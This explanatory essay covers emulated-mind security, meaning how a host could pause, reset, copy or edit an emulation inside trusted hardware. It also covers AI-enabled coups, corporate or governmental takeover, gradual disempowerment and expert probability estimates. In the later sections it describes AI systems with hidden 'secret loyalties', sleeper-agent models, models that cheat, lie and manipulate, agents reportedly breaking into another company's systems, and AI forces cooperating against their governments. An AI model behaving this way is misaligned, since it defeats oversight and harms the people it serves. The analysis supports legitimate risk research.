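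To make an emulation, according to a Gizmodo article on Robin Hanson's work, a neuroscientist would scan a particular brain in fine spatial and chemical detail, model how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and combine the models into one program. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 forum post written partly by AI, gives the mid-2040s as the earliest date in expert forecasts if AGI doesn't come first. Most of those forecasts concern simulating a brain for only a few seconds. The post estimates that one emulation would need the computing power of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of AI chip, which would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. At the lower price, a year of life would cost about $175 million. These figures are rough, and computation may become far cheaper before anyone scans a human brain.

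### What a host could do to one person

Suppose a company runs an emulation of a woman called Ruth. Her best protection today would be a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of a processor that shields code and data even from the machine's operating system. Engineers use TEEs for blockchains and cloud storage, so applying them to Ruth is an extrapolation.

If the company paused Ruth for a month, she would feel nothing, because her next thought would follow directly on her last. She would learn of the gap only from a date or a worried letter. A TEE would not prevent the company from pausing her. *TriHaRd* (2025), a paper on keeping reliable time inside TEEs, explains that the operating system still controls when each program runs and can interrupt it at will. Some Intel chips let a protected program detect interruptions, but it then has to get the time from another machine.

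The company could also change Ruth's speed. If it ran her at half speed, her daughter would seem to answer letters twice as fast, unless the company delayed the letters and slowed Ruth's clock to match. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how far digital clocks can be trusted, points out that many protected programs reach timers and the network only through the untrusted operating system. Newer Intel chips let a protected program read the processor's own cycle counter, but the reading is reliable only if the host hasn't rescaled it. In an interview with Gizmodo about emulation, Anders Sandberg discussed whether an emulated person would have a right to run in real time. Ruth would have a practical reason to want that right, since at a tenth of normal speed she could translate only a tenth as many contracts.

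Running at high speed could be worse for her if she were alone. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, think digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones, given enough hardware. At a thousand times normal speed, a weekend of solitary confinement would feel like five and a half years. At about five times normal speed, the maximum in the forum post, it would feel like ten days.

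Resetting Ruth to last Tuesday would remove everything she had learned since, including any suspicion of the company. She could discover the reset only from a record the company didn't control. Encryption alone doesn't help, because the old version of her is genuine. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes how a malicious host can give a protected program saved data that is correctly encrypted but out of date, and according to *Chimera* (2026), trusted execution environments still offer no guarantee against this. Some added defences detect the attack, but *Rollbaccine* (2025) notes that detection only turns it into a denial of service. The program refuses to run on the old data and may be unable to recover the new, so Ruth might never wake up. A stronger defence, *rollback resistance*, would also recover enough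 of the lost data for her to continue, though a hostile provider could still crash the machine.

Copying would not change the original Ruth, so she could not detect it from the inside. *The Forking Way* (2024) traces the problem in trusted execution environments (TEEs) to having no way to tell two instances of the same program apart. A program in state *s* that receives input *i* moves to state *f*(*s*, *i*). A host can start two instances from the same *s*, give one *i* and the other *j*, and get two different results.

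For Ruth, *s* might be her state of mind just before the company asks her to sign away her savings, and *i* and *j* two ways of asking. Suppose the company has twenty arguments, each with an independent 10% chance of persuading her (an invented figure). If it tries each on a fresh copy, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. It can then delete the copies and use an argument that worked on Ruth, who will think she has heard one reasonable proposal. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that such experiments could perfect an attack that works on every copy of a mind.

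*On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) presents Keyfort, a research design that blocks both resets and simultaneous copies, but Keyfort is for small connected devices. People outside could also help. If Ruth's daughter and solicitor compared their letters directly, they might find that they had been writing to different versions of Ruth.

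Current security protects best against editing, because a TEE is designed partly to stop the host from changing what is inside. But *SoK* notes many vulnerabilities that let an attacker alter protected code. The company may also have had Ruth's scan before it entered the TEE, and could have edited it then. She might never notice an edit that also removed her wish to undo it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved version of a mind watch the effects of each change and approve or veto it. This would protect Ruth only if the company could not edit or replace the earlier version too.

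Ruth would not notice if someone read her mental states. TEEs encrypt memory to prevent this, but in 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which use a small device placed between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) attributes both mainly to the encryption method, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text until the key changes. Fixing this requires changes to the processor. Guarding a data centre makes these attacks harder for outsiders, but it doesn't protect Ruth from whoever employs the guards.

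The company could also filter what reaches Ruth. A malicious host can intercept, reorder, discard or replay messages to a protected program. If Ruth and her daughter shared a secret key that the company could not read, Ruth could recognise a forged letter, and if they numbered their letters, she could notice a missing one. But the key would not help her detect a story that the company had left out of her morning newspaper, because she sees the outside world only through what the company shows her.

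Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the safety of brain emulation depends largely on whether attackers or defenders win in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in processor time, but easily stolen processor time would probably destabilise world politics. Publishing emulation software makes emulation safer if computers are secure, but may make it more dangerous if they are deeply and unavoidably insecure. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open development. They also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual.

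Strong property rights protect Ruth if she owns the processor time, but if the company owns it, perfect security against thieves still leaves her completely in the company's power.

### Resets and copies in present AI systems

Ruth's case resembles how developers normally treat AI models. A developer starts many instances of a model, ends them when their tasks are done, retrains the model, and restores an earlier version if the training goes badly. Bostrom and Shulman write that current training procedures would be "extremely unethical if used on humans" because they often involve frequent killing and replacement, manipulation, and a lack of informed consent.

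They think that many popular accounts of consciousness and moral status are compatible with some existing systems having a degree of both, but the criteria are in dispute, and they don't claim that today's systems are conscious. They recommend storing enough information to reconstruct the most advanced systems later, and suggest that spending perhaps 0.1% of a system's budget on this might be reasonable. Such an archive would keep it possible to treat those systems better later, and would also give whoever held it the power to restart them.

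### Groups of copies that accept deletion

Ruth would probably object to deletion. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman considers what might happen if some emulated people didn't. He uses *superorganism* for a group of related emulations whose members are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. An emulation need not be selfless to accept deletion. She might accept it because she cares about her projects more than her own survival and a copy will carry them on, or because she regards it as no worse than losing the memory of one evening. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers leaned towards the view that a person survives a teletransporter that destroys their body and builds an identical copy elsewhere.

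Such a group would have economic advantages. An employer could save a worker's state when she was rested and alert, start a copy from it for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also try different training methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. Ordinary emulations would want to escape both procedures.

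In his account, competition turns these advantages into dominance. People would make new copies as long as a copy could earn more than the rent on its hardware, and wages would fall until they just covered that rent. Then even a modest advantage would let one lineage outbid the others for hardware they needed to stay alive. A country could ban superorganisms, but if economies were doubling every few weeks, a country that allowed them could soon overtake it.

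Shulman also considers a war in which a first strike would destroy the enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could treat the losses like its everyday deletions and rebuild, so it might be much more willing to strike.

For permanent control, the loyalty of copies matters more than their productivity. A ruler could test one emulation for loyalty, then use billions of copies of that saved state as soldiers, officials and police, replacing each copy before its values can drift. There could be one such copy for every other resident. Shulman thinks this arrangement could enforce either a liberal democratic constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

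*Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, a seminar he gave at Oxford in January 2010, extended the argument to intelligent software in general, so it no longer depended on anyone scanning a brain.

### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson, whose work on the economics of emulation Shulman draws on, replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011) that successful systems often enforce shared values on a small scale but much less on a large one. For example, the parts of a brain are more united than a species, and a firm is more united than a nation. He sees no strong reason for emulations to be different. Identical values may not be enough for minds to coordinate well, and property, contracts and trade can help minds with different values coordinate.

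Hanson also doubts that loyalty would take little effort to maintain. He reads Shulman as treating values as a small file that a system could copy into every part of itself. In a large mind, values may be hard to separate from everything else, and parts that adapt to different circumstances may drift apart in ways that take a lot of effort to detect.

Constantly replacing copies from one template has another drawback. A copy that spends years learning engineering and another that spends years in sales may have no way to merge what they have learned. A group that keeps returning to a single saved mind might get the best all-rounder, but that mind could be much worse at each job than a specialist.

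Hanson thinks emulations could get most of the benefits Shulman describes through contracts. A person could agree before being copied that each copy would start with certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer pay for hardware. In a note added to the post, he grants that all the workers in some occupations might be copies of one intensely trained person, which would help them coordinate a little better. He sees no reason for this to spread to whole civilisations.

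Hanson describes this competitive world, which has many owners and no ruler, in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" means an emulation. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* reports that the book's uploads might still all live in a few giant cities, where a handful of large bombs could kill everyone. Whoever seized those cities would also control the hardware that runs nearly the whole population.

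Both writers expect fierce competition. Shulman assumes that a small advantage keeps growing until one kind of group dominates, and that only a power above the competitors could stop it. Hanson assumes that property rights hold, so selection acts on many specialised lineages within a system of law. Someone would have to enforce that law, and Shulman suggests that governments might need emulated police, and perhaps superorganisms to keep those police loyal. If he is right, Hanson's market could depend on enforcers powerful enough to end it.

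Hanson's economic argument is persuasive, because a group that stops learning would probably lose to rivals that keep learning. But lost innovation matters much less to a ruler with no rivals left. Such a ruler could use specialists in the factories and fresh copies of one loyal officer in the police.

### One mind with a million votes

If copies are people, they presumably have political rights. If a mind loyal to one party copied itself, and the number of minds doubled every day, after 20 days there would be 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, voters who all want the same thing.

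At the forum post's lowest price, running a million emulated people would cost about $21 billion an hour, so cost would at first prevent anyone from running them on that scale. Minds that were much cheaper to run would raise the problem sooner, if the law ever gave them votes.

Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of minds. They add that the law might limit the political power of illegally produced copies even if they have the same moral status as anyone else. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* also mentions requiring anyone who makes duplicates to share her own vote with them, so that if she made a million, each would have about a millionth of a vote.

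Vote-sharing stops a rich candidate from buying a majority, but it could harm Ruth. If the law treated her as the creator, the company could secretly make nine copies of her, edit them to support its candidate and leave her with a tenth of her own vote. A rule that made whoever ordered the copies share their vote with them would avoid this, if officials could find out who that was.

A related problem in computer science is the *Sybil attack*, in which one party starts many instances of a program to influence a system that expects separate participants. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (2023) recommends limiting who can start an instance. For digital minds, this would require knowing what runs on private computers. Bostrom and Shulman accept such monitoring, partly because an owner could imprison, abuse or copy a digital mind without anyone outside noticing.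 They suggest a digital inspector with full access that reports any crime and then discards its memory of everything else. Such inspectors could protect Ruth, but a single authority that ran them all could see into every digital mind, including hers.

Bostrom and Shulman call their propositions tentative and don't officially endorse them. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticises the list as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if the two had tried to adapt a declaration of human rights to beings it doesn't fit. A reply, apparently from one of the two, calls the list a working outline from an abandoned book. The criticism doesn't resolve the voting problem, which arises for any mind that can be copied and has a vote.

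### Whether many agents protect against one controller

A ruler who needs a thousand people to carry out a crime risks refusal from each of them. If each has an independent 1% chance of refusing, the probability that all thousand obey is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If the thousand are copies of one mind and all respond identically, the probability is 99%. Both figures are illustrative, and real agents would fall somewhere between the two cases.

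Statistics can describe agents that are only partly independent. If the errors of any two of *n* agents have correlation *ρ*, averaging their judgements removes only as much error as averaging those of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent agents would. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand agents, or even a million, reduce error about as much as ten independent ones.

Agents can share a vulnerability for several reasons. A developer might give all its systems a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve one party against the interests of their apparent users. Systems with similar training may have the same blind spots and be persuaded by the same argument. A host can halt or reset all the minds on its machines, however much they disagree. Agents that are independent of one actor may therefore still be completely exposed to another.

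| Arrangement | Could one host halt them all? | Could one developer have made them all secretly loyal? | Could one argument sway them all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one mind on one host | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minds from different developers on one host | Yes | No, unless the developers collude | Less likely |
| Copies of one mind on many hosts | No, unless the hosts collude | Yes | Yes |
| Minds from different developers on many hosts | No, unless the hosts collude | No, unless the developers collude | Less likely |

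Even the last arrangement would fail if the developers had all trained their systems on the output of one earlier model, or if every host depended on the same supplier for updates. Bostrom and Shulman think attackers may favour targets with such shared weaknesses.

Copies become less alike as they have different experiences, as Hanson argues about specialists. But a controller can decide how far they diverge, and copies that disagree about many cases could still agree about whom they serve. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes votes in which differences between copies help keep an institution faithful to its original goal.

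Having many agents would protect people only if the agents had different origins and no single party could retrain or switch off most of them. The agents would also need a way to communicate that no host controlled, since two copies who are told different stories by their host can't discover this unless they can compare them. Finally, the host would have to be unable to undo a refusal. A ruler whose human guard refuses an order has to find another guard, who may also refuse, but a host can reset the agent who refused and ask again in different words.

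Shulman sketches one arrangement that meets some of these conditions. Two states that distrust each other, each run by copies from its own lineage, could form joint inspection teams. Every member could raise the alarm by its own means, and all messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them. Each side could also inspect the system that housed the teams. Bostrom and Shulman identify a weakness in similar schemes for *treaty bots*, AI systems that enforce an agreement. If one side understands the technology much better than the other, it may be able to hide a flaw from the other side.

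## How one actor could gain control, and how likely experts think it is

A ruler with human guards depends on their cooperation, and some writers on AI regard that dependence as the most basic protection ordinary people have. If machines could do the work of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, someone might gain uncontested dominance, which is the starting premise of the argument that control could become permanent.

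### Why rulers have needed other people

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving only his own views, argues in the opening essay of the company's AI Futures blog (2026) that states have had to bargain with soldiers, officials and taxpayers because they need all of them. He thinks states may soon be able to use force without willing soldiers, collect their revenue from data centres and automate much of the bureaucracy. People might still vote for representatives, but they would have little left to bargain with.

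Historical evidence partly supports him. Christopher Armitage (2026), in *Regime Fragility in the United States*, reports that two-thirds of the dictators in a dataset by the political scientist Milan Svolik fell to their own insiders. *Extreme power concentration*, a forum post from the group EuroSafeAI, adds that officials can obstruct a ruler by working slowly, and that scholars model coups as coordination games. In such a game, each officer wants to be on the winning side, so his choice depends on what he expects the others to do. This favors a lawful government, because most officers expect the others to stay loyal to it.

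But needing other people has not always restrained a ruler. Stalin and Mao needed millions of helpers, found them, and ruled until they died. A ruler's need for helpers protects people best when many helpers object at once. It does much less for an unpopular minority or a population too frightened to act together. Loyal machines that could replace the helpers would remove even that limited protection.

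Oil states are probably the closest existing parallel to a government that doesn't need its people's work. They live on income from a resource and, according to the EuroSafeAI post, usually have a poor political record. But they still need human soldiers and police, so they test only part of Ball's argument.

### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state. It considers AI systems far more capable than today's, which could outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, attacking computer networks and planning strategy. It identifies three things that would make a coup easier: AI staff that obey one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable AI.

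A leader could acquire obedient AI staff without planning a coup. In one of Forethought's examples, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some of the remaining engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but the managers win by arguing that this would harm productivity. The system will then help with anything unethical but legal, which might include giving the company's next model a hidden loyalty. In another example, an army hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but don't make clear which comes first, so the robots will sometimes obey an illegal order.

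Forethought thinks company leaders are most likely to create secret loyalties in AI systems. A chief executive whose staff were already obedient AI systems could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would give its successors the same loyalty, and eventually an army might buy one of them. No other human would have to know about the loyalty. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Those demonstrations don't show that a loyalty would survive several generations of training or go undetected in an army's own tests.

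Exclusive access to AI is dangerous mostly because of how many copies one company could run. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a single AI company could run between one and ten billion copies of a human-level system, if such systems used computing power as efficiently as the brain does. Working around the clock, each copy would put in roughly five times the hours of a full-time employee, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. Even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, the company would have the equivalent of at least five million extra staff. A few executives or officials who kept such a workforce to themselves could develop weapons without hiring anyone who might alert the authorities, or hack the army's existing robots. They might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other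 forces from intervening.

Exclusive access would also make the other two dangers worse, because the best AI could advise a leader on which systems would support him and help him hide the systems' secret loyalty to him from inspectors. The threat doesn't depend on solving the alignment problem. A leader might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretended to serve him, and lose power to them later. If the systems were obviously unreliable, he would probably not try.

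### A head of state

In a scenario sketched by Forethought, a popular elected president orders AI systems for the whole executive branch and insists that they put his directives first, with only minimal checks on whether those directives are legal. Officials resign and newspapers protest, but the courts let him continue, and AI systems replace the officials who left. Meanwhile the armed forces automate because a rival power is doing the same. The government can now watch its opponents and spread propaganda much more cheaply. If the president later breaks the law openly, few soldiers remain who could refuse to help him, and a general strike would no longer stop the government's work. He can then replace the allies who brought him to power.

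*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post for Forethought's newsletter, considers how fewer than 25 people could end up controlling humanity's future. It attributes most of the risk to routes that involve a head of government, especially two of them. In one, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its ruler already controls his own country, so he mainly has to catch up with the leading developers abroad and then overpower the states that protect them. In the other, the head of a democratic government joins forces with a leading AI company. The company supplies the AI, and the leader commands the officials who would otherwise stop the company.

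The main obstacle for an elected leader seeking control is that he needs people's help until machines have replaced them. Legislators have to fund the robots, engineers have to write their rules, and officers have to accept them. Rich democracies have also survived well so far. According to the EuroSafeAI post, the political scientist Adam Przeworski noted that no democracy richer than Argentina in 1975 (roughly $14,000 per person in today's money) had ever fallen. The post suggests that Turkey may now be an exception. But if rich democracies survive because their governments need skilled and willing workers, automation could remove that protection.

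### A company after an intelligence explosion

A company has no army of its own, but it might build the technology that armies come to need. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes that the leading AI companies have stayed within a few months of one another. An *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems that do AI research, could make a lead of that size decisive. For example, if AI made research ten times faster, a company three months ahead would have a lead worth two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

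Cotra argues that an AI company could gain control because others would come to depend on its systems. Software developers already rely on AI to find and repair flaws quickly, because other people can use AI to find and exploit them. Auditors, police forces and armies may soon need AI for similar reasons. If one company's systems were far ahead, only those systems could defend anyone against them. A government that used them would rely on the company for its safety, and if the systems were loyal to the company, Cotra writes, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the government. The company could instead keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened even the US military.

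The main obstacle to a company taking control is its own government. nonplus attributes about 8 percentage points of the total estimated risk to routes that involve only company leaders, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The government could lose either advantage, because officials cannot easily judge a model that a company keeps to itself, and they may hesitate to send in troops whose weapons run on the company's software. A government is therefore much more likely to succeed if it acts while the company still needs the country's electricity, courts and police.

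Government intervention could move the danger from the company to the head of government. A reader who commented on Cotra's essay thinks that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company takeover, and that the executive branch might then decide what goals the AI has. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* nevertheless tentatively favours a government-led project, because corporate boards were not designed to control political power and a privately built AGI would by default serve either the chief executive or the company's governing body. An AGI that served the chief executive would probably lead to autocracy in practice, and even if it served the governing body, the chief executive might outwit the board or collude with it. The better choice seems to depend on the country, because a working legislature and independent courts can restrain a public project in ways that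 a captured legislature cannot.

Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Outsiders would have to check both. She sees a drawback in trying to keep several companies level, because a closer race would leave them less time to make their systems safe.

### How quickly one economy could overtake the rest

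A company or country might also become dominant by growing faster than others, without attacking anyone. Stead and Hobbs mention the possibility that a developer makes its AI widely available but captures almost all of the economic benefit. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country currently earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1%.

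Suppose one actor starts with 10% of world output and doubles its output every year, while everyone else's grows by 20% a year. These rates are illustrative, and even 20% is far faster than any large economy grows today. If world output starts at 100 units a year, then after five years the actor produces 320 units a year (10 × 2⁵) and everyone else produces about 224 (90 × 1.2⁵).

| Year | The actor's output | Everyone else's output | The actor's share |
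|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 1 | 20 | 108 | 16% |
| 2 | 40 | 130 | 24% |
| 3 | 80 | 156 | 34% |
| 4 | 160 | 187 | 46% |
| 5 | 320 | 224 | 59% |

Everyone else's share falls from 90% to 41%, but they end up about two and a half times as rich as before, which might make the change hard to oppose. An actor that started with 1% would need about nine years to pass half. The outcome depends on the difference between the growth rates, so if everyone doubled their output each year, the actor would stay at 10%. The EuroSafeAI post mentions that economists discuss possible growth of 30% a year in an economy no longer short of labour. If the actor grew at that rate and everyone else at 3%, it would need more than nine years to get from 10% to half.

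Physical limits could end the doubling early. Doubling an economy's output requires far more machines, electricity and raw materials, and it takes years to build power stations, mines and chip factories. Stead and Hobbs put the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chips at around 90%, so an actor that relied on TSMC could add computers only as fast as TSMC could supply the chips. If shortages stopped the doubling after two years, and the actor then grew no faster than the rest, its share would stay at 24%. The actor would also have to sell what it makes, and if it flooded the market with cheap software and goods, prices would fall and the value of its output would grow more slowly than the quantity.

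Other governments could also tax the actor, refuse to sell it minerals, copy its technology or seize its factories. In the example, their combined economy stays larger than the actor's for more than four years. Even after that, a poorer country with nuclear weapons would be hard to coerce. The actor reaches 59% only if everyone else keeps trading with it and fails to learn from it, and it would still need a way to resist force until it controlled them.

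### Gradual loss of human leverage

People could lose control without anyone planning a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human participation to function. As AI becomes the cheaper or better choice for more tasks, companies and governments will have less reason to look after people. These changes reinforce one another. A company that replaces its workers can spend some of the extra profit on lobbying and advertising for more automation, and a government that wanted to protect workers would come under pressure from the firms that by then paid most of its taxes.

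Wages and other payments for work make up about 55% of world output, according to the EuroSafeAI post. Suppose a government taxes all income at the same rate, so 55% of its revenue comes from workers. A tax strike by all of them would bankrupt it. If AI reduced the workers' share of income to 10%, the same strike would cost the government a tenth of its revenue, and it could probably ignore them. The 10% is invented, but any fall in the workers' share would make a strike less damaging.

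The woman with the memory aid might see all this as a series of unrelated events. Her employer lets her go, her party stops talking about jobs, and her friends spend their evenings with AI companions. She still votes, but a handful of people might in practice control the important political decisions by shaping what others read and which ideologies they adopt, as Rose Hadshar describes in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

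The main obstacle to this outcome is that people still have most of the power and could agree to slow the process down. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who hold back to be replaced by those who don't, and they expect the profits from automation to pay for more influence over voters and officials. Some existing institutions do resist such incentives. Retired people, for example, keep their votes and pensions although they no longer work, so economic leverage can't be the only thing that protects people. But the workers who pay for pensions expect to draw them later, while a company that owned the machines would have no similar reason to be generous.

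Gradual disempowerment might not put anyone in charge. Many firms and governments could keep competing, with AI systems making most of their decisions and no person able to change the general direction. This would lead to control by one actor only if ownership or command of the AI systems also became concentrated. However, a would-be ruler would find it much easier to subdue a population that had already lost its leverage.

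### Handing control to AI systems

People might also give control to AI systems on purpose. *Handoverism* is a recent name, used mostly by critics, for the idea that humans should let AI take charge. In late 2026 the news site Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that executives at other AI companies objected to the idea that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, a view they considered common inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

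Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he believed this. In the reply that Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Amodei says that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. He thinks the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI, because people should never give up self-determination for efficiency. He distinguishes governing from doing particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, but wants limits on AI doing some of those jobs too. He also says Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. Mowshowitz finds this consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public. The closest he found to contrary evidence was one slide from a 2023 company presentation that Amodei did not give.

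Others in the industry who reject handover include the alignment researcher Jan Leike and, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. The main obstacle to a deliberate handover is that almost nobody who could carry it out will defend it in public.

Mowshowitz doubts that their opposition amounts to a plan. He knows of no stable arrangement in which superintelligent AI exists and humans stay in control, and he thinks every alternative to handover is worse, except not building it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes to use AI to monitor AI and to keep trustworthy systems ahead of untrustworthy ones, but he expects people to lose control if they stay on the current path. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon says that organisations have long succeeded by giving more of themselves over to AI, whatever they set out to do. A company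 could therefore hand over control through many small decisions that each made business sense. The safety organisation Apollo Research wants governments to get regular reports on how much of the development process companies have already automated.

AI systems might also take control that nobody offered them. In the lecture series *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026) argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, points to an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. He thinks the agents followed almost the same course as an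 attempted takeover would, except that they didn't treat humans as obstacles and weren't trying to take over completely.

*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, offers a less alarming interpretation of the incident. It finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, though it agrees that software can do terrible damage without volition. Its two writers have long experience of environmental debates and claim no special knowledge of AI. The question of volition matters less for security than for forecasting a takeover. A victim needs the same defences either way, but a takeover requires agents that keep pursuing power after they have finished their task.

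The main obstacle to such a takeover is that people can notice it and switch the systems off. Christiano thinks this is harder than it sounds, because security at the leading companies is weak. If one of them paused to make its most powerful system safe, somebody might steal the system and run it elsewhere. Cotra describes a worse case, in which both the American and the Chinese armed forces depend on AI systems with goals of their own. Those systems might cooperate against both governments even if their goals differed, and neither government could then call on its own forces for help.

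In a comment quoted in the EuroSafeAI post, Davidson points out that an AI takeover closely resembles an AI-enabled coup. In both cases, people build superhuman AI and the AI seizes power, either for itself or for a small group. Keeping humans in essential positions would therefore help against both.

### What the estimates refer to

None of these routes has happened, so there is no success rate to measure. The available probabilities are judgements by individuals or panels, and they refer to different events.

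The post by nonplus gives a probability of about 23% that a group of fewer than 25 will control humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem. Removing those assumptions means multiplying 23% by the chance that both hold. With invented chances of 80% for superintelligence this century and 60% for successful alignment, the result is 0.8 × 0.6 × 23%, or about 11%.

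*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts gave anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and revised their answers. They placed power centralization among the five most severe of 24 risks. Even assuming that governments and companies took pragmatic precautions, they gave it a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, as they did for only four other risks. Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks reached 10%, so the estimates with precautions are more useful for comparing power centralization with other risks.

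A catastrophe in this survey could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a less tangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as authoritarian lock-in. A few dominant firms could cause $100 billion in losses without controlling anybody's mind, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have thought mainly about money because it is easy to quantify. They also suspect that lock-in is closer in severity to a hundred million deaths than to one million.

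Christiano says that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip. He thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies, but hopes the odds would be better than that. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes the podcaster's summary of another Christiano estimate, a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This second estimate covers only whether such a system could exist, and the system might never attempt a takeover.

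| Estimate | Event | Conditions | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control humanity's future | Superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved | About 23% |
| nonplus, routes with company leaders only | The same | The same | About 8% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Power centralization causes a catastrophe by late 2030 | Pragmatic precautions | Over 10% |
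| Christiano | AI systems take over | People build AI as fast as they can | About 50% |
| Christiano, in Patel's summary | AI exists that could overthrow the government within a year | No slowdown | About 33% |
| Caplan | A totalitarian world government emerges within a thousand years and lasts at least another thousand | None | 5% |

The 23% from nonplus applies only if alignment succeeds, so adding it to Christiano's 50% would overstate the chance of losing control to somebody or something. If a takeover has a 50% chance, and alignment has succeeded whenever no takeover happens, that chance is 50% + 0.5 × 23%, or about 62%. Even this figure combines one person's forecast for reckless development with another person's forecast for a world that may have been more careful.

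Extinction is a different event from lock-in, since people under permanent control would still be alive. An expert could therefore consider extinction unlikely and lock-in likely. Common Dreams reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, while Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put it at roughly 3% this century.

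### Judgement presented as measurement

The Breakthrough Journal essay objects to how people use numbers like these. It urges readers to examine the actual path to each catastrophe, and the assumptions and mathematics behind claims that only seem precise and empirical. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a forum post, illustrates this concern. It gives a probability of over 50% that the current trajectory leads by default to stable autocracy, and presents a simulation, calibrated to current data, in which the time for effective intervention runs out around 2027. Data on how fast AI is replacing workers can inform part of such a model, but can't establish how voters and legislators will respond to something that has never happened. The author asks readers to challenge the assumptions.

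Splitting a forecast into steps doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a takeover requires four things to happen in turn, and a forecaster gives each a 60% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all four happen is then 0.6⁴, or about 13%. With 70% for each step, it would be 24%, nearly twice as much, and few people could explain why they chose one figure over the other for an event without precedent.

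The more careful forecasters acknowledge this. nonplus gives wide ranges and says the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Saeri and colleagues say that their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Their 95% confidence interval for another risk, dangerous AI capabilities, runs from about 17% to 26%, but it describes uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, so a larger panel would narrow it even if every member were wrong.

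Agreement among the specialists is weaker evidence than it would be in a large field. The EuroSafeAI post estimates that perhaps a dozen people work full-time on extreme power concentration. Finnveden co-wrote both the coup report and *AGI and Lock-in*, and Forethought published the coup report, the 23% estimate and MacAskill's work on path dependence. People who think a risk is serious are also more likely to spend their careers on it. The Delphi panel included a much wider range of people, but the question they answered was also much broader.

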